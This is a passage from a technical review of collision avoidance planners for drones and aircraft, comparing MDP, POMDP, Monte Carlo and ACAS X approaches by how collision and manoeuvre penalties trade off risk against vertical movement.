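The researchers kept the collision penalty at 1,000 and raised the manoeuvre cost. Each cost in the table below is the penalty for one step at the highest vertical speed, and slower climbs and descents have proportionally smaller penalties.

Only the ratio of the manoeuvre cost to the collision penalty affects the policy, so raising the manoeuvre cost is equivalent to keeping it fixed and lowering the collision penalty. The second column gives the equivalent collision penalty for eight of the 11 settings.

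| Manoeuvre cost per step at full vertical speed | Equivalent collision penalty if that cost were 1 | Risk ratio | Mean vertical speed (ft/s) | Mean vertical acceleration (ft/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10,000 | 0.0007 | 14.2 | 2.12 |
| 0.50 | 2,000 | 0.0010 | 7.7 | 1.68 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.0031 | 5.0 | 1.59 |
| 1.25 | 800 | 0.0228 | 4.1 | 1.57 |
| 2.00 | 500 | 0.0367 | 3.1 | 0.93 |
| 5.00 | 200 | 0.0635 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
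| 10.00 | 100 | 0.1708 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 30.00 | 33 | 0.4320 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Script only, no system | – | 1 | 4.3 | 0.17 |

Over the whole range, as the ratio of the collision penalty to the manoeuvre penalty falls by a factor of 300, the risk ratio rises by a factor of about 620 and mean vertical speed falls from 14.2 to 1.0 ft/s. Each increase in the manoeuvre penalty raised the risk and reduced vertical movement, as the theory predicts when each policy is optimal for its own penalty ratio.

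The risk removed by each extra foot per second of vertical speed varies widely with the manoeuvre cost. Lowering the cost from 1.25 to 1.00 adds 0.8 ft/s and removes about 2% of the risk present without a system. Lowering it from 1.00 to 0.10 adds another 9.2 ft/s but removes only another 0.24%. Each extra foot per second prevents about 90 times as many NMACs in the first case as in the second.

Raising the cost from 1.00 to 1.25 increases the risk ratio more than sevenfold, from 0.0031 to 0.0228, but raising it again to 1.50 increases the ratio only to 0.0247. The break-even rule does not predict such a large initial increase. Twenty seconds at full vertical speed cost 20 at the 1.00 setting and 25 at the 1.25 setting. To be worthwhile, that manoeuvre would have to cut the chance of a single step in the protected zone by 2 percentage points at the first setting and by 2.5 at the second.

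Temizer and colleagues don't explain the jump. One plausible cause is the coarse division of the variables. All encounters within the same ranges receive the same action, so when a small change in cost changes the chosen action for one state, the ownship behaves differently in every encounter that passes through that state. If a few of those encounters carry large weights, the measured risk can change abruptly. The jump appears at the same setting when the ownship has noisy measurements, so sensor noise is not the cause, but both tests used the same model and encounters. A designer using such a model should therefore test settings on both sides of the chosen one.

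A rule with no optimisation served as a comparison. It accelerated the ownship downwards at 0.25 g if the intruder was above, and upwards if the intruder was below. With a perfect sensor, this rule had a risk ratio of 0.00001, lower than any of the computed policies. It also gave the ownship a mean vertical speed of 33 ft/s, nearly 2,000 ft/min, because it reacted to every aircraft within five nautical miles.

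A more selective rule extrapolated both flight paths and made the aircraft climb 200 ft if the predicted vertical separation was too small. Its risk ratio was 0.017 at a mean vertical speed of 5.6 ft/s. The computed policy with a manoeuvre cost of 0.75 had a risk ratio of 0.0014 at 5.5 ft/s, about a twelfth of the risk with nearly the same vertical movement.

### Encounters that became more dangerous

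In a few encounters, the ownship was more likely to have an NMAC with the system than without it. Temizer traces these cases to intruders that cross the ownship's altitude at high speed and would, by luck, have missed it by a wide margin. The system does not have access to the intruder's scripted path, so it accounts for all the ways the intruder might move, and its manoeuvre can reduce a separation that would have been ample.

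Suppose an intruder is 600 ft above the ownship and descending at 40 ft/s, 20 seconds before closest approach. If it keeps descending and the ownship stays level, it will pass 200 ft below. But if it levels off early, it could end up at the ownship's altitude, and the system may descend to guard against this. If the ownship descends 150 ft and the intruder does not level off, only 50 ft will separate them. The decision to descend could still have been the best available, because it would have prevented an NMAC if the intruder had levelled off. Such cases are one source of induced NMACs, which also occur with TCAS.

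### What the reward left out

At every manoeuvre cost of 1.25 or more, the ownship had a lower mean vertical speed than its script called for. At 1.25, the risk also fell by a factor of 44, so the extra safety appears to have required no additional vertical movement.

The ownship could lower its manoeuvre cost by levelling off from a planned climb or descent. If it should be climbing at 1,500 ft/min and the system holds it level for 40 seconds, it ends up 1,000 ft below its planned altitude at no manoeuvre cost. Temizer and colleagues defended the simplification of treating level flight as the aim, arguing that it is good enough during a close encounter and that normal navigation can resume afterwards, though an air traffic controller who has just cleared the aircraft to climb might disagree.

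The mean vertical speeds therefore show how much the ownship climbed and descended, but not how often or how far it left its path. At a manoeuvre cost of 30, the ownship's mean vertical speed was less than a quarter of the scripted value, but the risk fell by more than half. Some of that reduction may have come from levelling off rather than from responding to traffic, since a scripted climb or descent can carry the ownship into an intruder's altitude. The researchers did not test a system that levelled off and ignored all traffic, which would have been a useful comparison.

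The reward also contained no penalty for acceleration. At a manoeuvre cost of 1.00, the ownship had nearly the same mean vertical speed as an aircraft following TCAS (5.0 against 5.1 ft/s), but its mean vertical acceleration was 4.6 times as high. It moved vertically in short, hard bursts, consistent with the policy's preference for full acceleration or none. For drones, Temizer suggests penalising acceleration instead of vertical speed, because high vertical speed causes no discomfort when nobody is on board, while high acceleration puts more demand on the engines.

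The second planner in Temizer's thesis includes a cost for leaving the path. It represents the next 30 seconds of flight as 30 points, one second apart, and repeatedly adjusts the turn, vertical acceleration and airspeed at each point to lower the total cost. It replans when the next measurement arrives. Each foot per second of vertical speed adds 1 to the cost and each foot of displacement from the path adds 0.01, so being 1,000 ft off the path adds as much as climbing at 600 ft/min. Entering the protected zone around the intruder adds between 2,000 and 9,000, depending on how deep the ownship goes.

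This still did not make the ownship follow its script, because the planner had no access to the rest of it and Temizer substituted level flight. In 100 encounters chosen to be difficult, with a perfect sensor, the planner had a risk ratio of zero and a mean vertical speed about a fifth lower than the script's. Unlike the MDP, it could also turn.

The same planner can become more cautious if it assumes worse behaviour from the intruder, as it can with a larger collision penalty. With the TCAS sensor, it allows for an intruder moving in any direction by surrounding it with a zone that grows by 50 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally for each second ahead. When Temizer raised these rates to 100 ft and 900 ft without changing the penalties, the risk ratio in the difficult encounters fell from 0.0055 to 0.00002 and the mean vertical speed rose by 58%.

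### Why the simpler model suited the TCAS sensor

Besides a perfect sensor, the researchers modelled three realistic ones, all with a range of five nautical miles. The TCAS model covers every direction and misses an intruder in 1% of measurements. To use the existing MDP with this sensor, they added a simple filter called an alpha-beta tracker. It predicts the intruder's next position from its last estimated position and speed, then corrects the position and speed estimates by a fixed fraction of the error.

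The tracker passes on a single best estimate and discards the uncertainty, but this hardly affected performance. At a manoeuvre cost of 1.00, the risk ratio was 0.0033, against 0.0031 with a perfect sensor, though the flight was rougher, with 35% more vertical acceleration. By contrast, the rule that commanded a 200 ft climb whenever it predicted too little vertical separation performed badly with the noise, and the aircraft's mean vertical speed rose from 5.6 to 19.6 ft/s.

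The researchers also built a full POMDP for the TCAS sensor and solved it with SARSOP, a program that concentrates on the beliefs a good policy is likely to reach rather than all possible beliefs. SARSOP improves its policy in stages and bounds how far the current one falls short of the best. With the MDP's states and actions, it would have needed days to produce even a rough first policy. The researchers therefore cut the actions to three (full acceleration up, full acceleration down, or none) and the states to 3,366. They also enlarged the protected zone. SARSOP then took about an hour to start and another three to five hours to reach an acceptable policy.

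Because each policy took so long, they did not repeat the POMDP experiment at a range of costs. They reported their best result, at a manoeuvre cost of 0.1, and it was worse than the MDP's in both respects:

| System with the TCAS sensor | Manoeuvre cost | Risk ratio | Mean vertical speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP | 0.10 | 0.0028 | 14.1 |
| MDP with tracker | 0.10 | 0.0009 | 13.2 |
| MDP with tracker | 0.75 | 0.0024 | 5.1 |
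| TCAS version 7 | – | 0.0612 | 5.1 |

With a manoeuvre cost of 0.75, the MDP had slightly less risk than the POMDP and little more than a third of the POMDP's vertical movement. Temizer and colleagues concluded that an MDP is the right choice for this sensor. They had already noted that small measurement errors seldom change the best action in this problem.

The POMDP in the test was smaller than the full-size problem and was solved only approximately, so the result does not show that it is better to ignore uncertainty. An exact solution of the full-size POMDP would do at least as well, in its own model, as any combination of tracker and MDP. The results with a perfect sensor give a rough idea of how much these simplifications mattered. With no measurement errors, the POMDP had a risk ratio of 0.0012 and a mean vertical speed of 18.7 ft/s, compared with 0.0007 and 14.2 ft/s for the MDP at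 the same nominal cost. With the TCAS sensor, the benefit of representing uncertainty was too small to make up for the coarser model.

### Comparing the policies with TCAS

The POMDP's risk ratio was about 20 times lower than that of TCAS. Temizer and colleagues warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because their simulated pilot waited five seconds before following the first TCAS advisory and 2.5 seconds before each later one, while the drone responded at once. TCAS's one advantage was that the pilot could accelerate at 0.35 g after the first advisory, while the drone was limited to 0.25 g. TCAS also moved the aircraft much less. The researchers claimed only that their POMDP was performing well.

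At a cost of 0.75, the MDP has the same vertical speed as TCAS and a risk ratio 25 times lower. However, an aircraft with TCAS follows its script until it receives an advisory, so most of its 5.1 ft/s comes from planned climbs and descents. The MDP can cancel planned climbs and so manoeuvre more for avoidance at the same vertical speed. Nobody measured departures from the script, so these results cannot establish which system disturbed the flight less.

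### Radar and camera

The radar and the camera cover only 110 degrees to either side of the nose and 15 degrees above and below it. Each misses 1% of intruders within view and gives a false detection 1% of the time when none is in view. The radar measures range and elevation, with a typical elevation error of one degree. The camera is twice as accurate in elevation but does not measure range.

Both sensors are poor at determining whether a distant intruder is above or below the ownship. At five nautical miles, an error of one degree corresponds to 530 ft of altitude, more than five times the vertical limit of an NMAC. At one nautical mile, the same error corresponds to about 106 ft, but the narrow field of view becomes a problem as the aircraft get closer. An intruder 1,000 ft away horizontally is out of sight if it is more than 270 ft higher or lower. The sensor also tilts with the aircraft,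 so the ownship often loses sight of the intruder as soon as it begins to avoid it.

The researchers solved a POMDP for each sensor, using the same penalties each time. The table compares these policies with the simple rule of accelerating away from any visible intruder.

| Sensor | POMDP risk ratio | POMDP mean vertical speed (ft/s) | Simple rule, risk ratio | Simple rule, mean vertical speed (ft/s) |
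|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.0012 | 18.7 | 0.00001 | 33.0 |
| TCAS | 0.0028 | 14.1 | 0.00001 | 32.9 |
| Camera | 0.035 | 28.6 | 0.047 | 19.5 |
| Radar | 0.063 | 23.6 | 0.051 | 19.2 |

At the same stated penalty ratio, the ownship manoeuvred more with radar than with a perfect sensor, yet its risk was more than 50 times as high. The same ratio can therefore lead to very different levels of risk, because each reduction in risk requires more manoeuvring when the sensor is poor.

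The radar policy was worse than the simple rule in both risk and vertical speed. The camera policy reduced risk by about a quarter compared with the rule but increased vertical movement by nearly half. Temizer and colleagues inferred from the camera's lower risk ratio that accurate vertical measurements matter more than accurate horizontal ones when a system avoids traffic by climbing and descending. That is plausible, but the two sensors had different observation models, each with its own approximations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy.

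### Manoeuvring to look for traffic

In simulation, the drone using the camera policy pitched up and down repeatedly, especially at the start of an encounter. This behaviour follows from the belief update, even though the reward has no term for searching. A manoeuvre that brings a hidden intruder into view makes the belief more accurate, which allows a better choice of escape.

At a vertical speed of 2,500 ft/min, the limit in these tests, the drone's flight path slopes by about 8 degrees at 180 knots and 14 degrees at 100 knots. If the nose follows the flight path, a full climb or descent tilts the camera by at least half of the 15 degrees it can see above or below its centre. Changing altitude can also help the drone judge distance. A 100 ft change alters the angle to an intruder 1,000 ft away by nearly 6 degrees, but to one five nautical miles away by only 0.2 degrees, which is less than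 the camera's error.

The penalty ratio determines whether such a search is worthwhile. In the camera model, each step of climbing or descending carries a penalty of 0.1, so a ten-second search adds 1. Each step with an intruder in the protected zone adds 500. The search is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the expected time in the zone by more than 0.002 steps, for example by lowering the chance of a single step there by more than 0.2 percentage points. With a manoeuvre penalty of 30, the same search would add 300 and would have to lower that chance by more than 60 percentage points, so the drone would hardly ever search.

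A system that acts on a single best estimate has no reason to search, because it treats the intruder's position as already known. Temizer makes this point about simplified methods in general, including the QMDP approximation. Searching helps little with the TCAS sensor, which covers every direction, but much more with a camera, so the extra work of solving a POMDP is most likely to be worthwhile with a camera.

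However, the search made the drone manoeuvre heavily. Its mean vertical speed was 28.6 ft/s (about 1,700 ft/min), more than two-thirds of the maximum, so it must have been climbing or descending for most of each encounter. The reward did little to discourage this because it included no penalty for reversing direction or disturbing other traffic.

### Gains from a better model at the same penalties

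With the penalties held fixed, two corrections to the sensor models in the 2009 report affected the risk as much as large changes in the penalties did in the perfect-sensor test. Temizer and colleagues' first radar model treated all measurement errors within a certain region as equally likely. Replacing this with a rough bell curve, in which small errors are more likely than large ones, lowered the risk ratio from 0.677 to 0.063. For the camera, they adjusted a safety margin in the model's viewing angles, and the risk ratio fell from 0.110 to 0.035.

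The coarse ranges caused errors that neither correction could remove. While an intruder moves within one wide range of distances, the POMDP receives the same observation repeatedly, and its estimate of the intruder's speed falls to nearly zero. When the intruder crosses into the next range, the observation suddenly changes and the estimated speed becomes much too high. Narrower ranges would reduce the error, but adding a couple of ranges to each variable tripled the number of states, from about 3,000 to more than 9,000, and increased the solving time from half an hour to over five hours. Bai and colleagues later avoided dividing the state into ranges, and reported up to 70 times less risk than with these early models.

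## Online search and continuous-state planning

Temizer and colleagues used coarse ranges because their solvers needed a finite list of states. A planner can avoid this requirement by sampling possible situations from the belief, simulating what could follow from each, and averaging the costs. Wolf (2009), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Using Monte Carlo Real-Time Belief Space Search*, did this during the flight, planning only for the aircraft's current situation. Bai and colleagues did it before the flight to build a policy that the aircraft can look up. Both methods keep exact positions and speeds, but a collision that appears in none of the samples has no effect on the plan, whatever its penalty.

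### Planning during the flight

Wolf's planner describes an encounter with 21 numbers, ten for each aircraft (such as its position, heading, speed and vertical rate) and one for the time. It represents the belief by *particles*. Each particle is a guess at all 21 numbers, with a weight that reflects how well it fits the measurements from the TCAS sensor. To predict the intruder's motion, the planner draws manoeuvres from Lincoln Laboratory's encounter model, so its simulated intruders behave like the aircraft in the radar data.

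Wolf measured manoeuvre cost, which the grid-based tests did not. The planner received the ownship's planned path, and the cost of each five-second step was the average distance from that path in feet, plus the NMAC penalty if the step contained an NMAC. A penalty of 1,000 therefore equals the cost of flying 1,000 ft off the path for one step.

Every five seconds the planner chooses among six options: climb at 1,500 or 2,000 ft/min, descend at either rate, fly level, or follow the planned path.

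1. The planner updates the belief. It moves each particle forward and weights it by the likelihood of the latest measurement.
2. It ranks the six options by simulating each one for five seconds from 10 particles. Later steps can only add to the cost, so the average is an optimistic estimate of the option's total.
3. It takes the most promising option and simulates it from 100 particles, each with its own random intruder manoeuvre.
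4. It generates three measurements that the sensor might return at the end of those five seconds. Reweighting the 100 particles for each measurement gives three possible future beliefs.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 from each future belief until it has looked 15 seconds ahead. The option's total is its cost over the first five seconds plus the average, over the three beliefs, of the best cost found from there on.
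6. It compares this total with the optimistic estimate for the next option. If the estimate is already worse, the planner skips that option and all those ranked below it.
7. The ownship flies the best option for five seconds, and the process starts again.

Suppose that following the planned path has a total cost of 40. Descending at 1,500 ft/min from level flight puts the ownship about 60 ft off its path on average over the first five seconds. The cost of that deviation alone exceeds 40, so the search can skip, or prune, every branch that starts with this descent. Six options and three measurements lead from each belief to 18 others, so a three-step search can contain 6,175 beliefs. In Wolf's simplest encounters, pruning removed 87 to 98% of them.

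Pruning can also discard the best option, because the optimistic estimate comes from only 10 particles. If one of them contains an NMAC and the penalty is 10¹⁵, the estimated cost rises by about 10¹⁴ and the planner drops the option, however small the true risk. Wolf suspected an error of this kind in one test where the ownship started back towards its path five seconds late.

### Wolf's test of the NMAC penalty

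In one of Wolf's simple encounters, two aircraft in level flight at the same altitude approach on parallel paths 900 ft apart. They pass safely unless the intruder turns. Of 30 intruder paths drawn from the encounter model, one led to an NMAC. The ownship kept its path when the NMAC penalty was 1,000, but descended about six seconds before the aircraft passed when it was 10¹⁵. These results agree with the break-even rule. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1-in-30 risk of an NMAC has an expected penalty of about 33, which is less than the penalty for a single five-second descent.

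For a broader test, Wolf generated a million encounters and picked 100 in which the aircraft would pass within 700 ft of each other both horizontally and vertically. Wolf removed 24 of these because each took more than an hour to simulate. The table gives the results for the other 76.

| System | NMAC penalty | NMACs | Mean distance from planned path (ft) | Mean miss distance (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
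| None | – | 36 | 0 | 404 |
| Wolf's planner | 10⁰ (1) | 35 | 47 | 435 |
| Wolf's planner | 10³ | 34 | 48 | 436 |
| Wolf's planner | 10⁷ | 30 | 49 | 440 |
| Wolf's planner | 10¹⁵ | 29 | 50 | 440 |
| TCAS | – | 1 | 108 | 581 |

A larger penalty reduced NMACs and increased the distance from the path, as the theory predicts, but both effects were small. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10¹⁵ prevented six NMACs, and raising it further prevented no more. TCAS prevented all but one NMAC, but with about twice the distance from the path. Because the planner makes random choices, a difference of one or two NMACs between settings may be due to chance.

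Most of the ownship's deviation from its path had little to do with traffic. At the smallest penalty, avoiding an NMAC is hardly ever worth a manoeuvre, yet the ownship was 47 ft off its path on average. A likely cause is the combination of five-second commands and the planner's simplified model of the ownship, which ignores limits on vertical acceleration. In the table, the larger penalties added only about 3 ft.

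### Rare collisions and the number of samples

Wolf attributed the floor of 29 NMACs to the samples: with these settings, the planner could not identify the remaining NMACs before they happened. Suppose that the ownship will have an NMAC with probability 1 in 1,000 if it keeps its path, and that the planner draws 100 samples. The probability that none of them contains the NMAC is

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

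With 100 samples, the planner estimates the risk as zero about 90% of the time. The penalty then cannot affect the choice, because any finite penalty multiplied by zero is zero. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one sample contains the NMAC, and the estimate is 1 in 100, ten times the true risk of 1 in 1,000. The probability of missing the NMAC falls to 37% with 1,000 samples and to 5% with 3,000.

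The number of samples also sets a penalty ratio above which a further increase has no effect. With 100 equally weighted samples, the smallest risk the planner can register, other than zero, is 1%. If a manoeuvre would remove the risk and its cost applies once, a single sample with an NMAC is enough to trigger it at any ratio above 100. The ownship then manoeuvres about 10% of the time, whatever the ratio:

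| Penalty ratio | Best choice at a true risk of 1 in 1,000 | How often the ownship manoeuvres with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Keep the path | 10% |
| 10,000 | Manoeuvre | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | Manoeuvre | 10% |

At a ratio of 200 the ownship manoeuvres too often, and at the higher ratios it hardly ever manoeuvres when it should. Wolf's results at the two largest penalties fit this pattern. If one particle in 100 has an NMAC, a penalty of 10⁷ adds 100,000 ft to the expected cost, far more than the aircraft could depart from its path in 15 seconds. Increasing the penalty to 10¹⁵ should therefore change little, and the number of NMACs went from 30 to 29.

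The planner draws new samples every five seconds, and the risk usually rises as the aircraft get closer. A later search may therefore sample an NMAC that an earlier one missed, but the ownship then has less time to escape.

Adding particles helped in the 900 ft encounter, where, at a penalty of 10¹⁵, the ownship kept its path with 10 particles and climbed with 3,000. But in the 76 encounters, increasing the particles from 10 to 1,000 only reduced the NMACs from 31 to 28, so a shortage of particles is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without a collision avoidance system, 36 of these encounters ended in an NMAC, and a few seconds before an NMAC, an accurate belief should give it a probability far above 1 in 1,000.

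The number of simulated measurements mattered more. Increasing it from one to three at each step reduced the NMACs from 34 to 29, though six did no better than three. The starting belief may also contribute to the problem. The planner calculates the intruder's vertical speed from altitude reports one second apart and gives every particle the result as if it were exact. With a typical error of 50 ft in each report, the calculated speed has a typical error of about 70 ft/s, or more than 4,000 ft/min. Adding particles does not correct this error, because they all start with the same speed. Wolf did not test this possibility.

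Better settings would also have been slower. Wolf judged that matching TCAS would take too much computation for use in flight, at least with the thesis's software, and suggested faster code and parallel processing. Wolf also suggested enlarging the zone that counts as an NMAC during planning. If doubling the zone's dimensions makes an entry four times as likely, the chance that 100 samples include at least one entry rises from 10% to 33%. The designer would then have to lower the penalty to offset the additional entries.

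### Building a policy in advance without a grid

Monte Carlo Value Iteration, which Bai and colleagues used, does the sampling before the flight, when hours are available instead of seconds. It produces a *policy graph*, in which each node is a command and each arrow leaving a node corresponds to a possible sensor measurement. In flight, the aircraft carries out the command at its current node, takes a measurement, and follows the matching arrow to the next node. It does not have to calculate a belief, because the current node reflects what it has measured so far.

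In the drone model, the graph starts with nine nodes, each of which repeats one of the nine available commands indefinitely. The algorithm then adds nodes one at a time:

1. It picks a belief that the aircraft could reach and draws sample states from it.
2. For each command, it simulates one step from every sample and generates a sensor reading.
3. From the resulting state, it simulates what would happen if the aircraft continued from each existing node.
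4. For each possible reading, it finds the node with the best average result. It then finds the command with the best overall average.
5. It adds a node for that command, with an arrow from it to the best node for each reading.

With nine commands, nine nodes and 17 possible readings, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ ways to connect a new node. The algorithm avoids searching them all by choosing the best node separately for each reading, which takes only 81 simulations per sample.

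Sampling error remains, and the collision penalty affects it. Bai and colleagues give an upper limit on the error from adding a node. This limit is proportional to the largest reward or penalty in the model and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. If the collision penalty is made ten times as large and the manoeuvre penalty is unchanged, keeping the same limit takes 100 times as many samples. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit.

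### The three-dimensional model and its results

The model gives each aircraft a position in three dimensions, a heading, a horizontal speed and a vertical speed, which makes 12 numbers. The horizontal speeds stay constant. Even a coarse grid over this space could have hundreds of millions of states, while the best grid-based solvers could then handle only about 100,000. The nine commands combine accelerating up, down or not at all with turning left, right or not at all. The intruder accelerates and turns at random, so unlike Wolf's planner, the model uses no radar data to predict the intruder's motion.

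The reward is −10,000 for an NMAC and −0.1 for each step of manoeuvring. The sensors are a camera and a radar with the same fields of view as in the grid-based studies. Their readings still fall into four bearing ranges, four elevation ranges and, for the radar, three distance ranges. At one nautical mile, each elevation range covers about 800 ft of altitude.

Bai and colleagues computed each policy in at most eight hours and tested it on the 15,000 encounters that Temizer and colleagues had used. They also built a two-dimensional model without a grid, in which the ownship could only climb and descend.

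| Model | Camera: risk ratio | Camera: mean vertical speed (ft/s) | Radar: risk ratio | Radar: mean vertical speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, grid | 0.0351 | 28.6 | 0.0634 | 23.6 |
| Two dimensions, no grid | 0.0174 | 31.0 | 0.0217 | 29.5 |
| Three dimensions, no grid | 0.00066 | 27.9 | 0.00089 | 26.9 |

The reported reduction of up to 70 times is for radar, from 0.0634 to 0.00089, and the reduction for the camera is about 53 times. Removing the grid accounts for a factor of only 2 to 3, while moving to three dimensions accounts for a factor of about 25. Most of the gain therefore came from a model in which the ownship can turn and the planner can represent sideways separation. Removing the grid made it possible to solve that model.

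The factor of 2 to 3 is also less certain than the factor of 25. The grid results come from the earlier study, which applied a penalty of 500 for each step inside an enlarged zone, so the penalties changed along with the solver. The lowest risk ratios are as uncertain as in the earlier tests, so the difference between 53 and 70 means little.

The safer policies still made the ownship climb and descend a great deal. Its mean vertical speed was about 27 ft/s, compared with 4.3 ft/s when it followed its script. Some of this movement was a search for traffic. With the camera policy, an ownship that detects nothing turns right for two steps to scan a wider area. If it still detects nothing, it flies level instead of turning left to search the other side.

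The policy graphs for the three-dimensional problem had only 59 nodes for the camera and 43 for the radar. Bai and colleagues attribute their small size to how simple the problem becomes once the ownship has detected the intruder, when a short, simple manoeuvre is usually enough. Most of the planning concerns what to do before detection. Graphs this small are practical for an engineer to inspect or for software to check.

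### Varying the manoeuvre penalty without a grid

Bai and colleagues repeated the three-dimensional camera test with larger manoeuvre penalties, and so with lower penalty ratios.

| Manoeuvre penalty per step | Stated ratio | Risk ratio | Mean vertical speed (ft/s) | Mean turn rate, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.00066 | 27.9 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 0.0013 | 25.1 | 89% |
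| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0022 | 26.9 | 98% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.097 | 23.9 | 55% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 6.3 | 24% |

Doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 multiplied the risk by 44 but reduced the mean vertical speed by only 11%. This model has no grid over its states, so the jump did not come from coarse grid ranges, which could explain a similar jump in the grid-based tests. Any policy that distinguishes only a few dozen situations may behave this way, since changing one command affects many encounters at once.

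The turn rate fell by almost half at the same point, so a more specific cause may be that the ownship stopped turning to search for traffic and detected some intruders too late. At the lowest setting, two steps of turning to search incur a total penalty of 0.2, so the search is worthwhile if it lowers the NMAC probability by 0.002 percentage points. At a penalty of 2 per step, the required reduction is 0.04 points. Bai and colleagues do not explain the jump, but they note that the amount of manoeuvring does not vary exactly monotonically with the penalty, as the second and third rows show.

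*Integrated Perception and Planning in the Continuous Space*, by Bai, Hsu and Lee, later extended continuous-state planning with an algorithm that also avoids dividing the measurements into ranges. *Point-based Value Iteration* (2023) extended it to sensors that rely on neural networks, and one of the paper's two test cases is an aircraft collision avoidance system.

### Newer ways to account for rare collisions

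Importance sampling, which Wolf had suggested as a next step, draws dangerous events more often than they occur and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. If an event has probability p and the planner draws it with probability q, its weight is p/q. Suppose the planner draws the 1-in-1,000 NMAC one time in ten. Each sample that contains it has a weight of 0.01, so the average estimate of the risk is still 1 in 1,000. The chance that 100 samples contain no NMAC falls from 90% to about 0.003%, so the penalty can again affect the planner's choice.

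Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, added importance sampling to DESPOT, an online planner that searches a tree built from a limited number of sampled futures. In one test, a simplified version of aircraft collision avoidance, an aircraft crosses a grid towards an obstacle that moves at random. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for each diagonal move. With 500 sampled futures, the average penalty was 1.05 for the ordinary planner and 0.44 for the better of two versions with importance sampling.

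Luo and colleagues tested the penalty more directly in a driving simulation, in which a small vehicle drove among six pedestrians. Each planner completed 15,000 runs. Raising the collision penalty hardly reduced the collision rate, whereas importance sampling cut it to nearly a quarter, with similar travel times. They concluded that the ordinary planner was probably missing some of the critical events.

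This technique requires knowing which events to sample more often, though. For the vehicle, the researchers studied earlier near-collisions and hand-picked events such as a pedestrian suddenly changing direction. For the simplified aircraft problem, their software learned the sampling probabilities from 50,000 simulations. Encounters that the designers did not anticipate and the simulations did not cover would remain rare in the samples. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, uses the same technique. It samples hazardous intentions more often for road users whose paths may cross the car's, and leaves the other road users' probabilities unchanged.

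*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces the average cost of a step with the average over the worst sampled cases, such as the worst 10%. With 200 equally weighted particles, that is the worst 20, so a single collision counts ten times as much as in the ordinary average. For a rare collision, this is equivalent to making the collision penalty ten times as large, and it has the same limitation. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, 200 particles contain no collision 82% of the time, and the worst 20 then look as safe as the rest. The tests include a maze game and a task of pushing an object past an obstacle, which the planner sometimes gave up to avoid the risk.

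A planner may also miss a collision that lies beyond the end of its search. In *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, Kim and Kurniawati (2025) sample possible futures much further ahead. They tested their method on a helicopter emergency that takes about 150 planning steps but does not involve avoiding other traffic.

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) tests its planner on aircraft collision avoidance. The planner uses a neural network, trained on simulated encounters, to estimate the probability of failure from the current belief. During the search, this estimate covers everything beyond the last simulated step. The planner works under a limit on the failure probability instead of an NMAC penalty. The test is a small vertical problem much like the textbook head-on encounter, with the same 50 m limit for a failure.

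| Version | Failures in 100 runs | Mean cost of alerts and reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 0% | 0.74 |
| Search without the neural network | 32% | 0 |
| Failure estimate only, one step ahead | 0% | 1.62 |

Without the network, the planner incurred no alert cost, so it apparently never told the ownship to manoeuvre. About a third of the runs ended in failure, so a shortage of samples probably does not explain the lack of alerts. The search more likely stopped before the aircraft met and did not account for the danger beyond that point. The failure estimate alone prevented every failure, but it more than doubled the cost of alerts and reversals. The full planner also had no failures in 100 runs, but that is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, so the test is far too small to measure the low risks that aviation requires.

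## How ACAS X turns costs into avoidance advice

ACAS X does the long calculation on the ground. For every situation on a grid, a computer works out the expected cost of each advisory, weighting each modelled outcome by its probability. These outcomes include rare collisions, which a planner that samples possible futures during the flight can miss. The aircraft carries the results as a table. In flight, the system looks up the costs for its present situation and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

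This method uses a grid again, which limits the number of variables, as it did for Temizer and colleagues. Much of the design is therefore meant to keep the table small.

### The variables in the table

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe an early version of the table, which they developed at Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It has five variables:

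- the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, from 1,000 ft below to 1,000 ft above in steps of 100 ft
- the ownship's vertical rate, up to 2,500 ft/min in either direction in steps of 250 ft/min
- the intruder's vertical rate, with the same range and steps
- the advisory in force and the number of seconds until the pilot responds to it, which together have 23 possible values
- the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, written τ, from 0 to 40 seconds

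Multiplying the number of values for each variable gives about 8.7 million states. A single processor computed all the costs in less than a minute, and the table took up 263 MB.

The variable τ replaces all the details of horizontal motion. An intruder two nautical miles ahead and closing at 400 knots has a τ of 18 seconds, and so does one four nautical miles ahead and closing at 800 knots, so both use the same entries in the table. This works because a climb or descent has almost no effect on horizontal motion, so range and closing speed matter only because they determine how much time is left for the manoeuvre.

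The first advisory is always to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. After that, the system can cancel the advisory, reverse it or strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min, and it can later weaken a strengthened advisory. The model pilot takes five seconds to respond to the first advisory and three seconds to respond to later ones, so the table must include a countdown to the pilot's response as well as the advisory.

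Versions of ACAS X that also tell the aircraft to turn have a second table. Katz and colleagues list its variables as the range and bearing of the intruder, the difference between the two headings, both horizontal speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. This table summarises vertical motion, instead of horizontal motion, in a single number because a turn has little effect on vertical motion.

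### Two backward steps

Dynamic programming begins at τ = 0, when the outcome needs no prediction. The cost there is 1 if the aircraft are less than 100 ft apart vertically, and 0 otherwise. The calculation then moves back one second at a time. With k seconds left, the cost of advisory a in state s is

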